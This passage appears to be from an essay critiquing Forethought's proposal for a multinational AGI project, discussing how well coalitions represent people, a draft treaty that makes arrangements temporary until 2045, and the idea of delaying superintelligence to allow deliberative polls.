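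The note argues that including every country matters much less than avoiding rule by one person. Moving from a single ruler to a coalition that represents a hundred million people increases the number of people represented a hundred-million-fold, while expanding the coalition to all of humanity increases it less than a hundredfold. This assumes that a government's vote represents the values of everyone in the country. But the governments of X and Y, which represent 40 million people, would together choose the policy that both peoples like least. The note recognises a different gap in representation, that neither a coalition of democracies nor a worldwide democracy would represent future people, who make up most of those affected.

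Forethought's main safeguard against getting these choices wrong is to make them temporary. Under the draft treaty, members would agree on permanent arrangements within five years of building AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first, and by then they could use the AI to help them think. This is sensible, but the companion note warns that the first AGI project might become a world government in practice, in which case the members who had gained the most power would be deciding whether to share it.

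The alternative is to decide more beforehand. The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, called in July 2026 for delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). With that much time, X and Y could hold deliberative polls on the three policies before either government signed anything. They would probably have to repeat the polls, since most of the changes of opinion in Dallas had faded within ten months.
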